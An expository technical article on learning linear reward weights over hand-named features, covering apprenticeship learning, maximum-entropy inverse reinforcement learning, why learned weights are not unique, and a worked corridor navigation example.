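# Linear reward functions over hand-named features: what learned weights do and do not say about a robot's behaviour

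## What is a linear reward over named features, and what might a designer read from it?

A reward function assigns a number to each situation a robot can be in, and the robot's software searches for behaviour that makes the total as high as possible. A linear reward over named features is one of the oldest ways to write such a function, and probably the simplest. A designer picks and names a few features that code can measure, such as speed, distance to the nearest person or whether the robot has just hit something. Each feature is multiplied by a number, called its weight, and the reward is the sum of the results. Designers usually choose the features by hand and leave the weights to a learning algorithm, which estimates them from what people do or what they say they prefer.

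The algorithm produces a short list of numbers, each labelled in ordinary words. "Collision" might have a weight of −0.08 and "right lane" 0.03. A designer can naturally read this list as an account of what matters in the task and what the robot will do, and some researchers recommend the method partly for that reason. Whether the weights support this interpretation depends a good deal on how the algorithm arrived at them.

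### From states to feature expectations

The usual setting is a Markov decision process. At each step, the robot is in some state s (everything about the situation included in the model) and takes an action. It then moves to a new state, with probabilities that depend only on the current state and the action. A policy π is a rule that gives an action, or a probability for each action, in every state. Running a policy once produces a trajectory, the sequence of states the robot passes through.

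Most later work follows the version of this setting that Abbeel and Ng (2004) gave in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. Their version includes a discount factor γ, a number from 0 up to but not including 1. A reward that arrives t steps from now is multiplied by γ^t, so with γ = 0.9 a reward ten steps away counts for about 35% of its original value. Discounting makes earlier rewards count more and keeps the total finite when a run has no end.

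A feature, in exact terms, is a number that code computes from a state or a trajectory and to which a designer has given a name. Write φ(s) for the list of feature values in state s, and w for the weight vector, the list of weights in the same order. The reward is

R(s) = w · φ(s) = w₁φ₁(s) + w₂φ₂(s) + … + wₖφₖ(s).

The value of a policy is the discounted total reward it earns on average. Since w is the same at every step, it comes out of the sum and out of the average (E stands for the average over runs):

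value of π = E[Σ γ^t R(s_t)] = E[Σ γ^t w · φ(s_t)]
= w · E[Σ γ^t φ(s_t)] = w · μ(π).

The vector μ(π) lists the policy's feature expectations. Each entry is the average total of one feature, discounted over time, when the robot follows π. Two policies with the same feature expectations have the same average total discounted reward under every weight vector w, even if the robot's behaviour looks different.

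### The corridor example

A case small enough to check by hand is useful here. A robot drives down a corridor and has to pass a person who is standing in it. The designer has named two features. Feature 1 is minus the travel time in seconds, and feature 2 is minus the number of seconds the robot spends within 1 m of the person. (The minus signs turn both into things of which more is better, so that sensible weights are positive.) Three trajectories are open to the robot:

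| Trajectory | Feature 1: minus travel time | Feature 2: minus time within 1 m | Reward for w = (1, 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, direct | −10 | −4 | −14 |
| B, small detour | −12 | −1 | −13 |
| C, wide detour | −18 | 0 | −18 |

With both weights at 1, the robot takes the small detour, B. Choosing B over A adds two seconds of travel but removes three seconds of closeness, so the total reward rises by one. Choosing C over B adds six seconds of travel and removes only one second of closeness. The run is short, so the totals are undiscounted sums. A policy that chooses A or B with equal probability has feature expectations (−11, −2.5) and a value of −13.5, halfway between the values of A and B.

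In *Learning Side-by-Side Navigation for Personal Mobility Vehicles from Human Drivers*, Morales and Ferreri (2026) set out to make two single-seat electric vehicles travel side by side so that the passengers could talk. They recorded 409 minutes of driving by ten pairs of people in office corridors between 2.24 and 2.60 m wide, and used the recordings to fit weights on named terms. The planner uses eight terms, including the separation between the vehicles, speed, acceleration and progress along the route. The weights range from 0.53 for the bearing of the partner vehicle to 6.00 for sideways position in the corridor.

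Several of the weights in that list, which the planner uses, were engineered and differ from those fitted to the data, because the fit treats each instant separately and does not capture effects that build up over a run, such as the two vehicles swapping sides or spinning in place. Some of the behaviour does not come from the weights, because a separate layer of safety rules blocks any move after which the vehicle could not brake in time to avoid a collision, whatever the weights are.

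### Why designers write rewards this way

The oldest argument for a linear reward is computational. Once a policy's feature expectations are available, scoring it under a new weight vector takes a few multiplications. *A Framework for Designing Reward Functions* (Shi and Knox, 2026) takes this argument from Ng and Russell (2000) and adds one of its own. Its method learns weights from a person's answers, and each answer removes the part of weight space inconsistent with it. The boundaries of these cuts are flat only if the reward is linear.

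Data is also scarce, because a person will usually give a robot only a few demonstrations or answer a few questions. *Flexible Language-Guided Representation Editing for Adaptive Robot Behavior* (2026) argues that robots learning on the job can feasibly search for a reward only within a low-dimensional set, since learning directly from raw observations would need far more feedback. In *Active Preference-Based Gaussian Process Regression for Reward Learning*, Bıyık, Kochenderfer and Sadigh (2020) described a dilemma in which linear rewards are too rigid and more flexible ones need too much data. They tried to resolve it with a Gaussian process, a flexible statistical model that can still learn from fairly few comparisons.

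How restrictive the linear form is depends on the features. The reward has to be linear in φ, but φ can be any function of the state, so a designer can build nonlinear shapes into the features. The corridor's second feature does this by jumping at 1 m, so a robot at 1.01 m gets no penalty, while one at 0.99 m gets the same penalty per second as one that brushes against the person. Morales and Ferreri build most of their terms as distances from a preferred value, which lets a linear sum favour a moderate speed over both slower and faster ones. Abbeel and Ng mention the extreme case of a separate feature for every pair of state and action, which lets a linear reward express any reward but requires one weight per pair, too many for anyone to read.

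A linear reward captures only what the designer thought to include. The human drivers in the corridor study alternated between a staggered formation, about 0.65 m apart sideways, and an abreast one, about 1.41 m apart. The separation term has a single preferred value, so the automated pair settled at about 1.16 m, which matches neither formation. Morales and Ferreri consider this acceptable because the abreast formation is better for conversation, but no choice of weights would have reproduced the alternation. Katz, Maleki and colleagues (2021), in *Preference-based Learning of Reward Function Features*, address this kind of gap by having a neural network learn an extra feature alongside the hand-coded ones. The extra feature improved their predictions of people's choices in a driving task, but it has no name and needs interpreting afterwards.

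The last reason is readability. Shi and Knox count interpretability among the advantages of a linear reward. A designer can read through a list of eight named numbers quickly, though a short list is not necessarily informative.

Researchers still use the linear form. Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026), in *Asking Smarter Questions*, use it to teach a robot arm to carry a cup of coffee across a cluttered table. Four features matter in the task: distance to a laptop, height above the table, distance to a person, and how upright the cup is. An apple, a bowl, a fork and a marker are distractors whose true weight is zero. To grade the outcome in simulation, they take the 20 test trajectories that the learned weights rank highest and compute how much reward those trajectories earn under the true weights. A learner could score well on this measure even if its individual weights were some way off.

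### Where the weights come from

Writing down the weights by hand is hard even for specialists. Abbeel and Ng said that they could drive competently but could not state a reward for driving well. In *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts*, Muslimani, Du and colleagues (2026) asked 11 reinforcement learning practitioners to tune the eight weights of Lunar Lander, a simulated spacecraft landing task, to match an expert's preferences. Five of them could see only the total rewards their weights gave to pairs of recorded landings, and agents trained on their final rewards reached the landing pad in 20% of attempts on average. The other six also saw a running score of their agreement with the expert, and their agents reached the pad in 63% of attempts. The groups were tiny, but participants in both adjusted their weights more than 40 times on average, even though the task was a toy problem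 and the features had already been chosen.

The weights usually come from people's behaviour or their judgements. A demonstration is a recorded trajectory of a person doing the task. For each driving style in their experiment, Abbeel and Ng used a two-minute demonstration by one of them in a simulator. Inferring a reward from behaviour is called inverse reinforcement learning. In *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, Ng and Russell had already identified its main difficulty, which is that many different rewards make the same behaviour optimal. Every method therefore needs a rule for choosing one.

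The alternative is a preference query, in which a person sees two trajectories and chooses the better one. In *Active preference-based learning of reward functions* (2017), Sadigh, Dragan and colleagues argue that people find it difficult to demonstrate some things, such as the motion of an arm with many joints or an aggressive driving manoeuvre, and to assign a numerical reward to a trajectory. Comparing two trajectories is easier, and designers can make it easier still. In *Specifying Reward Functions for RL Without Environment Sampling* (2026), the two options never differ in more than two features, on the hypothesis that people reason more reliably about such pairs. Merker and colleagues start with ten demonstrations and then refine the weights with queries.

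People are not perfectly consistent, and a learning algorithm has to allow for that. The standard device is a model of noisy choice, which Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, use to bring demonstrations and comparisons under one formula. A person faces a set of options with rewards R₁, R₂ and so on, and picks option i with probability

P(i) = exp(β Rᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(β Rⱼ).

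The probability that a person chooses an option rises exponentially with β times its reward. Researchers call this the Boltzmann model, or the Bradley–Terry model when there are only two options. In a preference query, the options are the two shown on the screen. In a demonstration, they are all the trajectories the person could have produced. Nobody lists these for the person, and Jeon and colleagues warn that a wrong guess about which trajectories belong in the set can make the inference inaccurate.

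The rationality coefficient β sets how reliably the modelled person picks the option with the higher reward. Its inverse is called the temperature. At β = 0 the person chooses at random, and as β grows, the probability of choosing the best option approaches 1. In the corridor with w = (1, 1) and β = 1, a person comparing A with B prefers B with probability 1/(1 + e⁻¹), about 73%. A person demonstrating the task, with all three trajectories available, takes A about 27% of the time, B about 73% and C about 0.5%. At β = 0.1, these probabilities become 36%, 40% and 24%, close to random choice. The formula contains β and w only as a product, so a learner cannot distinguish a careful person with small weights from a careless one with large weights, which makes the size of a weight harder to interpret.

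### Four ways to read the vector

A designer with a learned w and a list of feature names might try to read four things from them, each more ambitious than it first appears.

A designer might read the sign of a weight as showing whether the person likes or dislikes that feature. Abbeel and Ng did roughly this with their five driving styles. For a "nice" driver, who avoids other cars and prefers the right lane, the algorithm produced −0.0767 for collisions and 0.0318 for the right lane, with smaller positive weights on the other lanes. For a "nasty" driver, who hits as many cars as possible, the collision weight was 0.2340. Abbeel and Ng remarked that the values "generally make intuitive sense", but noted that their theory guarantees nothing about any particular set of weights. Another of their drivers keeps to the middle lane and ignores all other cars, yet the collision weight was 0.0094,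 which by its sign would mean that the driver slightly likes collisions. That weight is tiny beside the 0.8126 on the middle lane, but a designer who dismisses it for that reason is judging it by its size rather than its sign.

A designer might also read a larger weight as a sign that the feature matters more. *QuickLAP* (2025), a study of driving preferences, lists the weights that define ideal behaviour in its simulator. In one scenario, speed has a weight of 5, lane position 2.5, leaving the road 20, traffic cones 40, other cars 50 and puddles 3. Almost any reader would use these numbers to rank the driver's concerns. *Deep Fictitious Play-Based Potential Differential Games for Learning Human-Like Interaction* (2025) assigns each driver at an intersection an individual weight, finds that large weights cluster around slow trajectories and small ones around fast trajectories, and interprets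 the weight as the driver's sensitivity to safety. That interpretation is plausible, but the finding is a correlation, and the same pattern might also arise if slow traffic offered drivers different options.

A more careful designer would look at a trade-off ratio, one weight divided by another, which gives how much of one feature is worth a unit of the other. In the corridor, w = (1, 1) means that a second near the person counts as much as a second of travel. With w = (1, 3), the robot would accept up to three extra seconds of travel to avoid each second of closeness. Expressing such ratios is arguably the purpose of the weights, since Abbeel and Ng introduced them as a statement of how a driver trades off different wishes. Ratios are also the reading most likely to end up in a design document, because an engineer and a safety officer can debate a statement like "three seconds of delay per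 second of crowding".

Finally, the designer might use the whole weight vector to predict what the robot will do. This works in the corridor, where the designer can compute three sums and pick the largest. It is harder on Abbeel and Ng's highway. One of their drivers stays off the road on the right and comes back only to hit cars in the right lane. The weights they report for this style include 0.0590 for the right lane, 0.0564 for the strip beside the road and 0.1079 for collisions. From these weights alone, a designer would expect the car to stay in the right lane, where it gets slightly more reward per moment and can also collide with other cars, but the learned controller spent 73% of its time off the road. The explanation probably lies in the nine of the fifteen features that their table omits, all of which concern the distance to the nearest car in the current lane.

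## How does apprenticeship learning find weights, and why are they not unique?

Abbeel and Ng's algorithm can work as intended and still produce weights as puzzling as the off-road driver's, because its guarantee covers how well the car drives, not which weights it finds. This stems from a difficulty that Ng and Russell encountered four years earlier.

### The reward that explains everything

In *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, Ng and Russell start with a Markov decision process that has no reward and a policy that they take to be optimal, and look for a reward that would make it so. They proved an exact test for whether a reward qualifies. In the form that The Gradient's *Learning from humans* gives it, with a₁ standing for whatever action the policy takes, the test is that for every other action a

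(P_a₁ − P_a)(I − γP_a₁)⁻¹ R ≥ 0 in every state.

R lists the reward of each state, P_a lists the probabilities of moving from each state to each other state under action a, and I is the identity matrix. The product (I − γP_a₁)⁻¹R gives the value of each state, which is the total discounted reward the policy earns from there on. So a reward meets the condition if, in every state, the policy's action leads to states that are on average at least as valuable as those reached by any other action.

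A reward of zero everywhere satisfies the condition, since the left-hand side is then zero. A constant reward also satisfies it, because it makes every state equally valuable. Both are consistent with any behaviour, including the demonstrator's. Even after excluding them, a large set of rewards still satisfies the condition.

In the corridor it is easy to work out the whole set. Suppose a demonstrator always takes B, the small detour. For B to be at least as good as A, the weights must satisfy

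−12w₁ − w₂ ≥ −10w₁ − 4w₂, which simplifies to 3w₂ ≥ 2w₁.

For B to be at least as good as C, they must satisfy

−12w₁ − w₂ ≥ −18w₁, which simplifies to 6w₁ ≥ w₂.

Apart from (0, 0), the weights that meet both conditions are all positive, with a trade-off ratio w₂/w₁ anywhere from 2/3 to 6. So the demonstration shows that this person dislikes both delay and closeness. But the most delay they would accept to avoid a minute of closeness could be anywhere from 40 seconds to six minutes. Recording the person again in the same corridor will not narrow this range, because every run along B gives the same information.

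To choose among the possible rewards, Ng and Russell preferred those under which the demonstrator's action beats the next best one by as much as possible, and capped the size of the rewards so that this gap could not grow without limit. They also subtracted a penalty, λ times the sum of the absolute rewards, to favour simple solutions with nonzero rewards in only a few states. For large state spaces, they wrote the reward as a weighted sum of features. According to lecture slides from Brown University (2024), they bounded the weights and checked the optimality conditions only at sampled states. They also penalised violations of these conditions rather than ruling them out, since a few features may not be enough to make the observed policy optimal.

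These preferences are reasonable, but they are Ng and Russell's, not the demonstrator's. In the corridor, changing them changes the weights recovered from the same driving. With both weights capped at 1, maximising B's lead over the runner-up gives (0.5, 1), a ratio of 2, while maximising the sum of B's leads over A and C gives (1, 1), a ratio of 1. Subtracting a penalty of λ times the sum of the weights from the second objective leaves the answer at (1, 1) for λ below 2. For λ between 2 and 3.2 the answer is (1, 2/3), where B only ties with A, and above 3.2 it is (0, 0), the all-zero reward again.

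Newer methods still have to avoid choosing the zero reward. *A Unified Linear Programming Framework for Offline Reward Learning from Human* (2024) estimates the set of rewards compatible with the data, then picks a non-degenerate one by maximising the expert's lead over a policy that is almost certainly worse, such as one that acts at random. In its experiments, a small number of bad trajectories was enough for this. This excludes the zero reward, but the choice is again made by a rule rather than by measuring what the expert wants.

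### Matching features instead of recovering weights

Abbeel and Ng instead wanted a policy that performs about as well as the demonstrator under the demonstrator's own reward, whatever that reward is. They assumed that every feature lies between 0 and 1 and that the absolute values of the true weights, w\*, add up to at most 1, so the reward at any step is between -1 and 1.

Suppose the robot has a policy π whose feature expectations lie within a distance ε of the demonstrator's, μ_E. Take any weight vector w of the permitted size. The difference between the two values is

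|w · μ(π) − w · μ_E| = |w · (μ(π) − μ_E)| ≤ ‖w‖ ‖μ(π) − μ_E‖ ≤ 1 · ε = ε.

The first inequality (Cauchy–Schwarz) holds because a dot product is never larger than the product of the two vectors' lengths. The last step holds because a vector's length is at most the sum of the absolute values of its entries, which here is at most 1.

The argument works for every permitted w, so it works for w\* even if we don't know what w\* is. In the corridor, a robot that always takes B earns exactly the same reward as the demonstrator, whether the true ratio is 1 or 5. This would be true even if the person liked being late.

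The bound means that a policy matching the demonstrator's features within ε can do at most ε worse than the demonstrator, and at most ε better. If the demonstrator drives badly by their own standards, the robot will too. Abbeel and Ng also allow for a true reward that is not quite linear in the features. The extra loss is then at most proportional to the linear form's largest error in any state.

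### The two algorithms

What remains is to find a policy with the right feature expectations, and this is where weights come in. The first version, which Abbeel and Ng call max-margin, goes like this:

1. Pick a policy at random and compute its feature expectations.
2. Find the weight vector w, of length at most 1, under which the demonstrator beats the best of the policies found so far by the widest margin. Call this margin t.
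3. If t is at most ε, stop.
4. Otherwise, use reinforcement learning to compute the policy that is optimal for the reward w · φ.
5. Compute the feature expectations of this new policy, add it to the collection and go back to step 2.

Step 2 is the inverse reinforcement learning step, which guesses a reward that the demonstrator might be maximising. It uses the same calculation that a support vector machine, a standard method for separating two classes of data points, uses to find the widest gap between them. Here the demonstrator is one class and all the policies so far are the other.

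The projection version replaces this optimisation with arithmetic. It keeps one point, μ̄, which is the feature expectations of some mixture of the policies found so far. After each new policy, it moves μ̄ to the point closest to μ_E on the line from μ̄ to that policy's feature expectations. The next weight vector is the remaining difference, w = μ_E − μ̄, and t is its length.

In the corridor, the projection version takes two rounds. The demonstrator takes B, so μ_E = (−12, −1). Suppose the random first policy is A, at (−10, −4). Subtracting A from B gives the first weight vector, (−2, 3). If read as preferences, these weights would describe a person who likes long journeys. The best trajectory for them is C, which scores 36, against 21 for B and 8 for A. The closest point to B on the line from A to C is (−12.8, −2.6), a mixture of 65% A and 35% C. Subtracting this point from B gives the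 new weights, (0.8, 1.6). B is best for these weights, so the robot matches the demonstrator exactly and the algorithm stops.

The last vector's ratio of 2 comes from the positions of A and C, because the vector has to be at right angles to the line between them. A designer will read it as the demonstrator's trade-off, two seconds of delay for each second of closeness, but it would be the same if the demonstrator's true ratio were 1 or 5. Starting from C gives a different first vector, (6, −1), which describes someone who likes being close to people, and then (0.8, 1.6) again. If the random first policy is B, the difference is (0, 0) and the algorithm stops at once. The guarantee then holds exactly, although the only weight vector the algorithm has computed is all zeros.

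In the max-margin version, the widest possible margin is zero once B is in the collection, and every weight vector with a ratio from 2/3 to 6 achieves it.

A more recent method uses w only as a direction in which to improve the policy, not as an estimate of the expert's reward. In *Non-Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Successor Feature Matching*, Jain, Wiltzer and colleagues (2024) set w to the expert's feature totals minus the learner's, rescaled to a fixed length. They call this vector a "witness" because it is the reward that most clearly separates the learner from the expert. It changes whenever the learner does, so the method never settles on one reward, and when the two match, the difference is zero and gives no direction. The method also learns its features, so the weights don't correspond to named features. On ten simulated control tasks with one demonstration each,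 it scored 16% higher on average than competing methods.

### What comes out, and how much data it takes

Abbeel and Ng's algorithm returns all the policies it found, but no final w. The stopping rule ensures that for every permitted weight vector, at least one of these policies performs within ε of the demonstrator or better. Which one does so depends on the true weights, so Abbeel and Ng suggest that the designer look through the policies and pick one that drives acceptably. With k features, the designer needs to examine at most k + 1 of them.

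Alternatively, the robot can mix the policies by picking one at random before each run, with suitable probabilities, and following it throughout. Its average feature totals are then close to the demonstrator's. *Apprenticeship Learning Using Linear Programming* shows how to convert such a mixture into a single policy with the same expected reward, partly because a single policy is easier to describe and more intuitive. Each weight vector the algorithm computed belongs to one policy in the mixture, and there may be no single weight vector that describes the whole mixture.

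A mixture can match the demonstrator's totals without ever behaving like the demonstrator. Suppose another demonstrator takes 14 seconds to get through the corridor and spends 2 of them within 1 m of the bystander, on a path that the robot cannot drive. The feature totals are (−14, −2), exactly halfway between A and C. A robot that chooses A or C with equal probability matches these totals on average, but on each run it either spends four seconds within 1 m of the bystander or takes the wide detour. B would be quicker and less intrusive than the demonstration, but matching does not favour it. *Maximum Entropy Semi-Supervised Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that a large number of policies usually satisfy the matching condition, so the behaviour, like the weights, is not unique.

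Abbeel and Ng prove that both versions stop after a number of iterations that grows no faster than

k / ((1 − γ)²ε²) · log(k / ((1 − γ)ε)).

The proof shows that as long as the remaining distance is more than ε, each new policy reduces it by at least a fixed factor. They also bound the number m of demonstrated trajectories. To come within ε of the demonstrator with probability at least 1 − δ, it is enough to have

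m ≥ 2k / (ε(1 − γ))² · log(2k / δ).

Neither formula contains the number of states, so a larger state space does not by itself raise the number of trajectories required. But the constants are large. With 15 features, as in the driving experiment, a tolerance of 5% of the largest possible total reward and a 5% chance of failure, the second formula gives about 77,000 trajectories. Abbeel and Ng used one per driving style. The bound is a worst case, and their other experiment suggests that it is very loose. On a simulated grid of 128 by 128 cells, with one feature for each of 64 blocks, the robot needed only a few demonstrations to come close to the expert's performance, far fewer than methods that copy the expert's actions.

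Even a huge number of trajectories would determine only the demonstrator's feature expectations, not the weights. Abbeel and Ng generated the true weights themselves in the grid experiment, so they could have checked how close the learned weights came to them. Their plots instead show the reward earned and the distance between feature expectations, which are the quantities the theory covers.

### A closer look at the driving weights

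The driving experiment had no true weights to compare with the learned ones. The simulated car travelled at 25 m/s, faster than all the traffic around it, and could steer into any of three lanes or drive off the road on either side. Each two-minute demonstration gave 1,200 readings. For each driving style, Abbeel and Ng ran the algorithm for 30 iterations and picked one policy by inspection. They judged that the car imitated the style in every case. They printed the weights that generated the chosen policy, so choosing a different policy from the 30 would have put different weights in the table.

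Here are two of the five styles, the middle-lane driver who ignores other cars and the driver who stays off the road on the right except to hit cars:

| Feature | Middle-lane driver: share of time | Weight | Off-road driver: share of time | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Off road, left | 0% | −0.0108 | 0% | −0.0001 |
| Left lane | 0% | −0.2765 | 0% | −0.0487 |
| Middle lane | 100% | 0.8126 | 0.3% | −0.0666 |
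| Right lane | 0% | −0.5099 | 29.1% | 0.0590 |
| Off road, right | 0% | −0.0154 | 70.6% | 0.0564 |
| Collision | 6.0% | 0.0094 | 6.0% | 0.1079 |

The shares of time are those of the human demonstrator. The five lane weights add up to zero in both columns of weights, and also in the other three styles, give or take rounding. We would expect this if each weight is proportional to the demonstrator's share of time minus that of a mixture of earlier policies. The car is always in exactly one of the five positions, so both sets of shares add up to 100% and the differences add up to zero.

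The middle-lane driver never used the left or right lane, yet the right lane's weight is almost twice as negative as the left lane's. Because the weights are differences, a weight where the demonstrator's share is zero reflects only how much time the earlier policies spent there, and they evidently spent nearly twice as long in the right lane as in the left. The more negative weight therefore doesn't show that the driver particularly dislikes the right lane. The driver avoided the strip beside the road just as completely, but the strip's weight is about 33 times smaller than the right lane's because the earlier policies hardly went there. None of this changes how the car drives, since staying in the middle lane earns more than any alternative and would still do so if the two unused lanes swapped weights.

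The small positive weight on collisions has the same cause. The middle-lane driver hit other cars slightly more often than the earlier policies did, simply because it did not avoid them.

The off-road driver's two weights on the right-hand side are nearly equal, although the demonstrator spent more than twice as long off the road as in the lane, because the earlier policies fell short by about the same amount on both. A third style, "right lane nice", keeps to the right lane and leaves the road only to avoid cars. Its shares of time are the exact reverse, with 70.6% in the lane and 29.1% off the road, and its weight for the lane is over 11 times its weight for the strip beside it. If the weights measured how much each driver likes each position, the off-road driver's weights would be roughly the reverse of these, but they differ by only 5%.

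Abbeel and Ng have a point when they say that the weights generally make sense, though this is much more true of the signs and broad contrasts than of the sizes and ratios. The collision weight has the right sign for all four drivers who either seek or avoid collisions. The two drivers in the table were in collision for the same share of time, one through indifference and the other on purpose, and the one who collided on purpose has a much larger collision weight, both in absolute terms and relative to the lane weights. The "nice" driver is supposed to prefer the right lane to the middle, the middle to the left, and any lane to driving off the road. Its weights are in that order, although the middle lane's weight is only 0.0001 higher than the left lane's.

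For some drivers, the printed weights may also be only a small part of the full weight vector. Abbeel and Ng do not state which version of the algorithm they used for driving. But the squares of the middle-lane driver's six printed weights sum to 0.997, which suggests they scaled each full vector to length 1, as the max-margin version does. If so, the six printed weights account for about 2.5% of the squared length for the off-road driver and under 1% for the nice driver. Nearly all the rest would be in the nine omitted distance features.

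### Choosing with a prior guess

Junca and Leiva (2025), in *Apprenticeship learning with prior beliefs using inverse optimization*, write that if the expert is optimal, the apprenticeship learning approach "finds an arbitrary element" of the set of costs (negative rewards) that fit the behaviour. They propose that the designer first write down a guess at the costs. Their method then looks for the costs closest to that guess among all those that make the expert optimal. Often no acceptable costs make a real expert exactly optimal, so a second version balances closeness to the guess against how well the costs account for the demonstration. A parameter α sets how much the guess counts.

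This makes the choice less arbitrary and the assumption open to debate, but it also changes what the designer can learn from the result. If the demonstrator in the corridor always takes B, the method returns any guess with a ratio between 2/3 and 6 unchanged, such as (1, 1) or (1, 5), so the designer only gets back the trade-off they put in. The method corrects only guesses outside that range. For example, if the designer starts with (1, 8), it returns a ratio of 6, the nearest one that still fits.

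## How does maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning settle on one weight vector?

Junca and Leiva ask the designer for the missing information. In *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2008), Ziebart, Maas and colleagues instead look for a rule that assumes as little as possible beyond what the demonstrations show. They point out that Abbeel and Ng's approach doesn't determine a unique reward or policy, since many rewards fit the same policy and many policies match the same feature totals.

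*Navigate Like a Cabbie* (Ziebart, Maas and colleagues, 2008) illustrates how different policies can match the same feature totals, using a driver who covers 136.3 miles of interstate and crosses 12 bridges in a month. A model could match both totals by packing all of the month's interstate mileage and every bridge crossing into a single looping trip, and using neither kind of road on any other trip.

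Maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning first settles the policy by picking one probability distribution over paths from all those that match the demonstrator's feature totals. The weights follow from that choice.

### Deriving the distribution

Entropy measures how evenly a distribution spreads its probability. If P(ζ) is the probability of path ζ, the entropy is −Σ P(ζ) log P(ζ). It is zero when one path is certain and largest when all paths are equally likely. Under the principle of maximum entropy, we choose the distribution with the highest entropy among those that fit the known facts. Any other choice would favour some paths without support from those facts.

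Here the known facts are the demonstrator's average feature totals, f̃. So the problem is to

maximise −Σ P(ζ) log P(ζ)
subject to Σ P(ζ) f(ζ) = f̃ and Σ P(ζ) = 1.

The standard tool for this is the Lagrange multiplier. Each constraint gets a number, which multiplies the amount by which the constraint is off, and the products join the quantity to be maximised. With one multiplier per feature, collected in a vector w, and another multiplier ν for the probabilities, this gives

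L = −Σ P(ζ) log P(ζ) + w · (Σ P(ζ) f(ζ) − f̃) + ν (Σ P(ζ) − 1).

At the maximum, the derivative with respect to each P(ζ) is zero:

−log P(ζ) − 1 + w · f(ζ) + ν = 0, so P(ζ) = exp(w · f(ζ)) · exp(ν − 1).

The last factor is the same for every path, and its only job is to make the probabilities add up to 1. Writing Z(w) for the sum of exp(w · f(ζ)) over all paths, the result is

P(ζ) = exp(w · f(ζ)) / Z(w).

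This is the Boltzmann model of noisy choice with β fixed at 1 and every possible path as an option, but it was derived without assuming a noisy chooser or even a reward. The expression w · f(ζ) has the form of a linear reward because the constraints are linear in the features, and the weights are the multipliers on those constraints.

### The corridor, worked through

Suppose a demonstrator takes A on 20% of runs, B on 70% and C on 10%. The average feature totals are (−12.2, −1.5). Dividing one path's probability by another's cancels Z(w), and taking logarithms leaves two linear equations:

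log(0.2/0.7) = −1.253 = 2w₁ − 3w₂
log(0.1/0.7) = −1.946 = −6w₁ + w₂

The solution is w ≈ (0.443, 0.713), a trade-off ratio of 1.61. When the demonstrator always took B, the ratio could be anywhere between 2/3 and 6. This demonstrator sometimes takes A or C instead, and how often it takes A rather than C determines the ratio.

Each weight is the rate at which the highest achievable entropy falls as its constraint gets more demanding. If the demonstrator were a tenth of a second faster on average, with the same closeness, the probabilities would have to be about 19.4%, 72.5% and 8.1%, and the entropy would fall from 0.802 to 0.755. That is 0.47 per second, close to the travel-time weight of 0.443 (the match becomes exact as the change shrinks to zero). In *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Gleave and Toyer (2022) call the multipliers "penalty weights" and say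 we are "(somewhat) justified" in interpreting them as reward weights, because the equations for the resulting policy closely resemble the ordinary ones for planning with a reward.

With three paths and two features, only one distribution matches the totals, so maximizing entropy had no effect on the result. If the robot can also drive the 14-second path from the previous section, D, more than one distribution matches. D's totals, (−14, −2), are halfway between those of A and C, so probability can move in equal amounts from A and C to D without breaking the match. The maximum-entropy distribution puts about 9% on D, although the demonstrator never took it, and the weights become (0.574, 0.887). The recordings and the demonstrator are the same as before, but adding one path to the designer's list of possible paths has made both weights more than 20% larger. Their ratio has dropped only to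 1.54.

### Finding the weights on a large map

Real problems have too many paths for this kind of algebra, so the algorithm climbs towards the answer. The weights that solve the entropy problem are also the ones that make the demonstrations most likely under the formula for P(ζ). The average log-likelihood is w · f̃ − log Z(w), and its gradient is

f̃ − Σ P(ζ) f(ζ),

the observed feature totals minus the totals the current weights predict. If the current weights predict too much of something, its weight goes down, and if they predict too little, it goes up. At the top of the hill the totals match, so Abbeel and Ng's guarantee about performance carries over.

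With all weights at zero, each path in the corridor has probability 1/3, and the predicted totals are (−13.33, −1.67). The gradient is (1.13, 0.17), so the first step raises the weight on travel time much more than the weight on closeness. After a step of 0.1 in that direction, the gradient is (0.06, 0.63). The predicted travel time is now nearly right, but the model gives path A far too much probability, so the next step mostly raises the weight on closeness.

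The hard part is computing the predicted totals, since the number of paths grows exponentially with their length. Ziebart and colleagues avoid listing them with two sweeps through the states. The backward pass starts from the states where a path can end, gives each a score of 1, and works back:

Z(action) = exp(reward of the step) × Z(next state)
Z(state) = sum of Z(action) over the available actions
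P(action) = Z(action) / Z(state)

The score of a state is therefore the sum of exp(total reward) over every path from that state to the end. The forward pass starts with probability 1 on the starting state, spreads it to later states according to the action probabilities, and adds up the expected number of visits to each state. Multiplying each state's expected visits by its features and summing over states gives the predicted feature totals.

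The corridor example can show how the backward pass works if it is split into two decisions. The robot first chooses whether to go straight or pull aside, and if it pulls aside, it chooses the small or the wide detour. With the weights above, exp(reward) is 0.00069 for going straight (A), 0.00240 for the small detour (B) and 0.00034 for the wide detour (C). The value for pulling aside is the sum for B and C, 0.00275, which gives it a probability of 80%. The robot then takes the small detour in 87.5% of those cases, so the probability of B is again 70%.

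### When there is one answer

If any distribution matches the totals, exactly one of those that do has the highest entropy, but there isn't always exactly one weight vector that produces it. Snoswell, Singh and Ye (2021) write in *Revisiting Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that the approach gives "a unique reward parameter solution", but this requires two further conditions.

The features must not be redundant. If some combination of them has the same total on every path, adding that combination to w multiplies every exp(w · f(ζ)) by the same factor. The factor cancels against Z(w), and no amount of data can detect the change. (The road categories in the taxi study below overlap in just this way.)

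The demonstrator must also be inconsistent enough. If B is always taken, its probability under the model is

1 / (1 + exp(2w₁ − 3w₂) + exp(−6w₁ + w₂)).

This is 73% for w = (1, 1), 99.3% for (5, 5) and 99.995% for (10, 10). It never reaches 100%, so a larger weight vector always fits better and the algorithm has no finite maximum. The same happens for any fixed ratio of the two weights strictly between 2/3 and 6. The 2010 proof by Ziebart and two of the same colleagues rules out this case by assuming that the distribution gives every action some probability.

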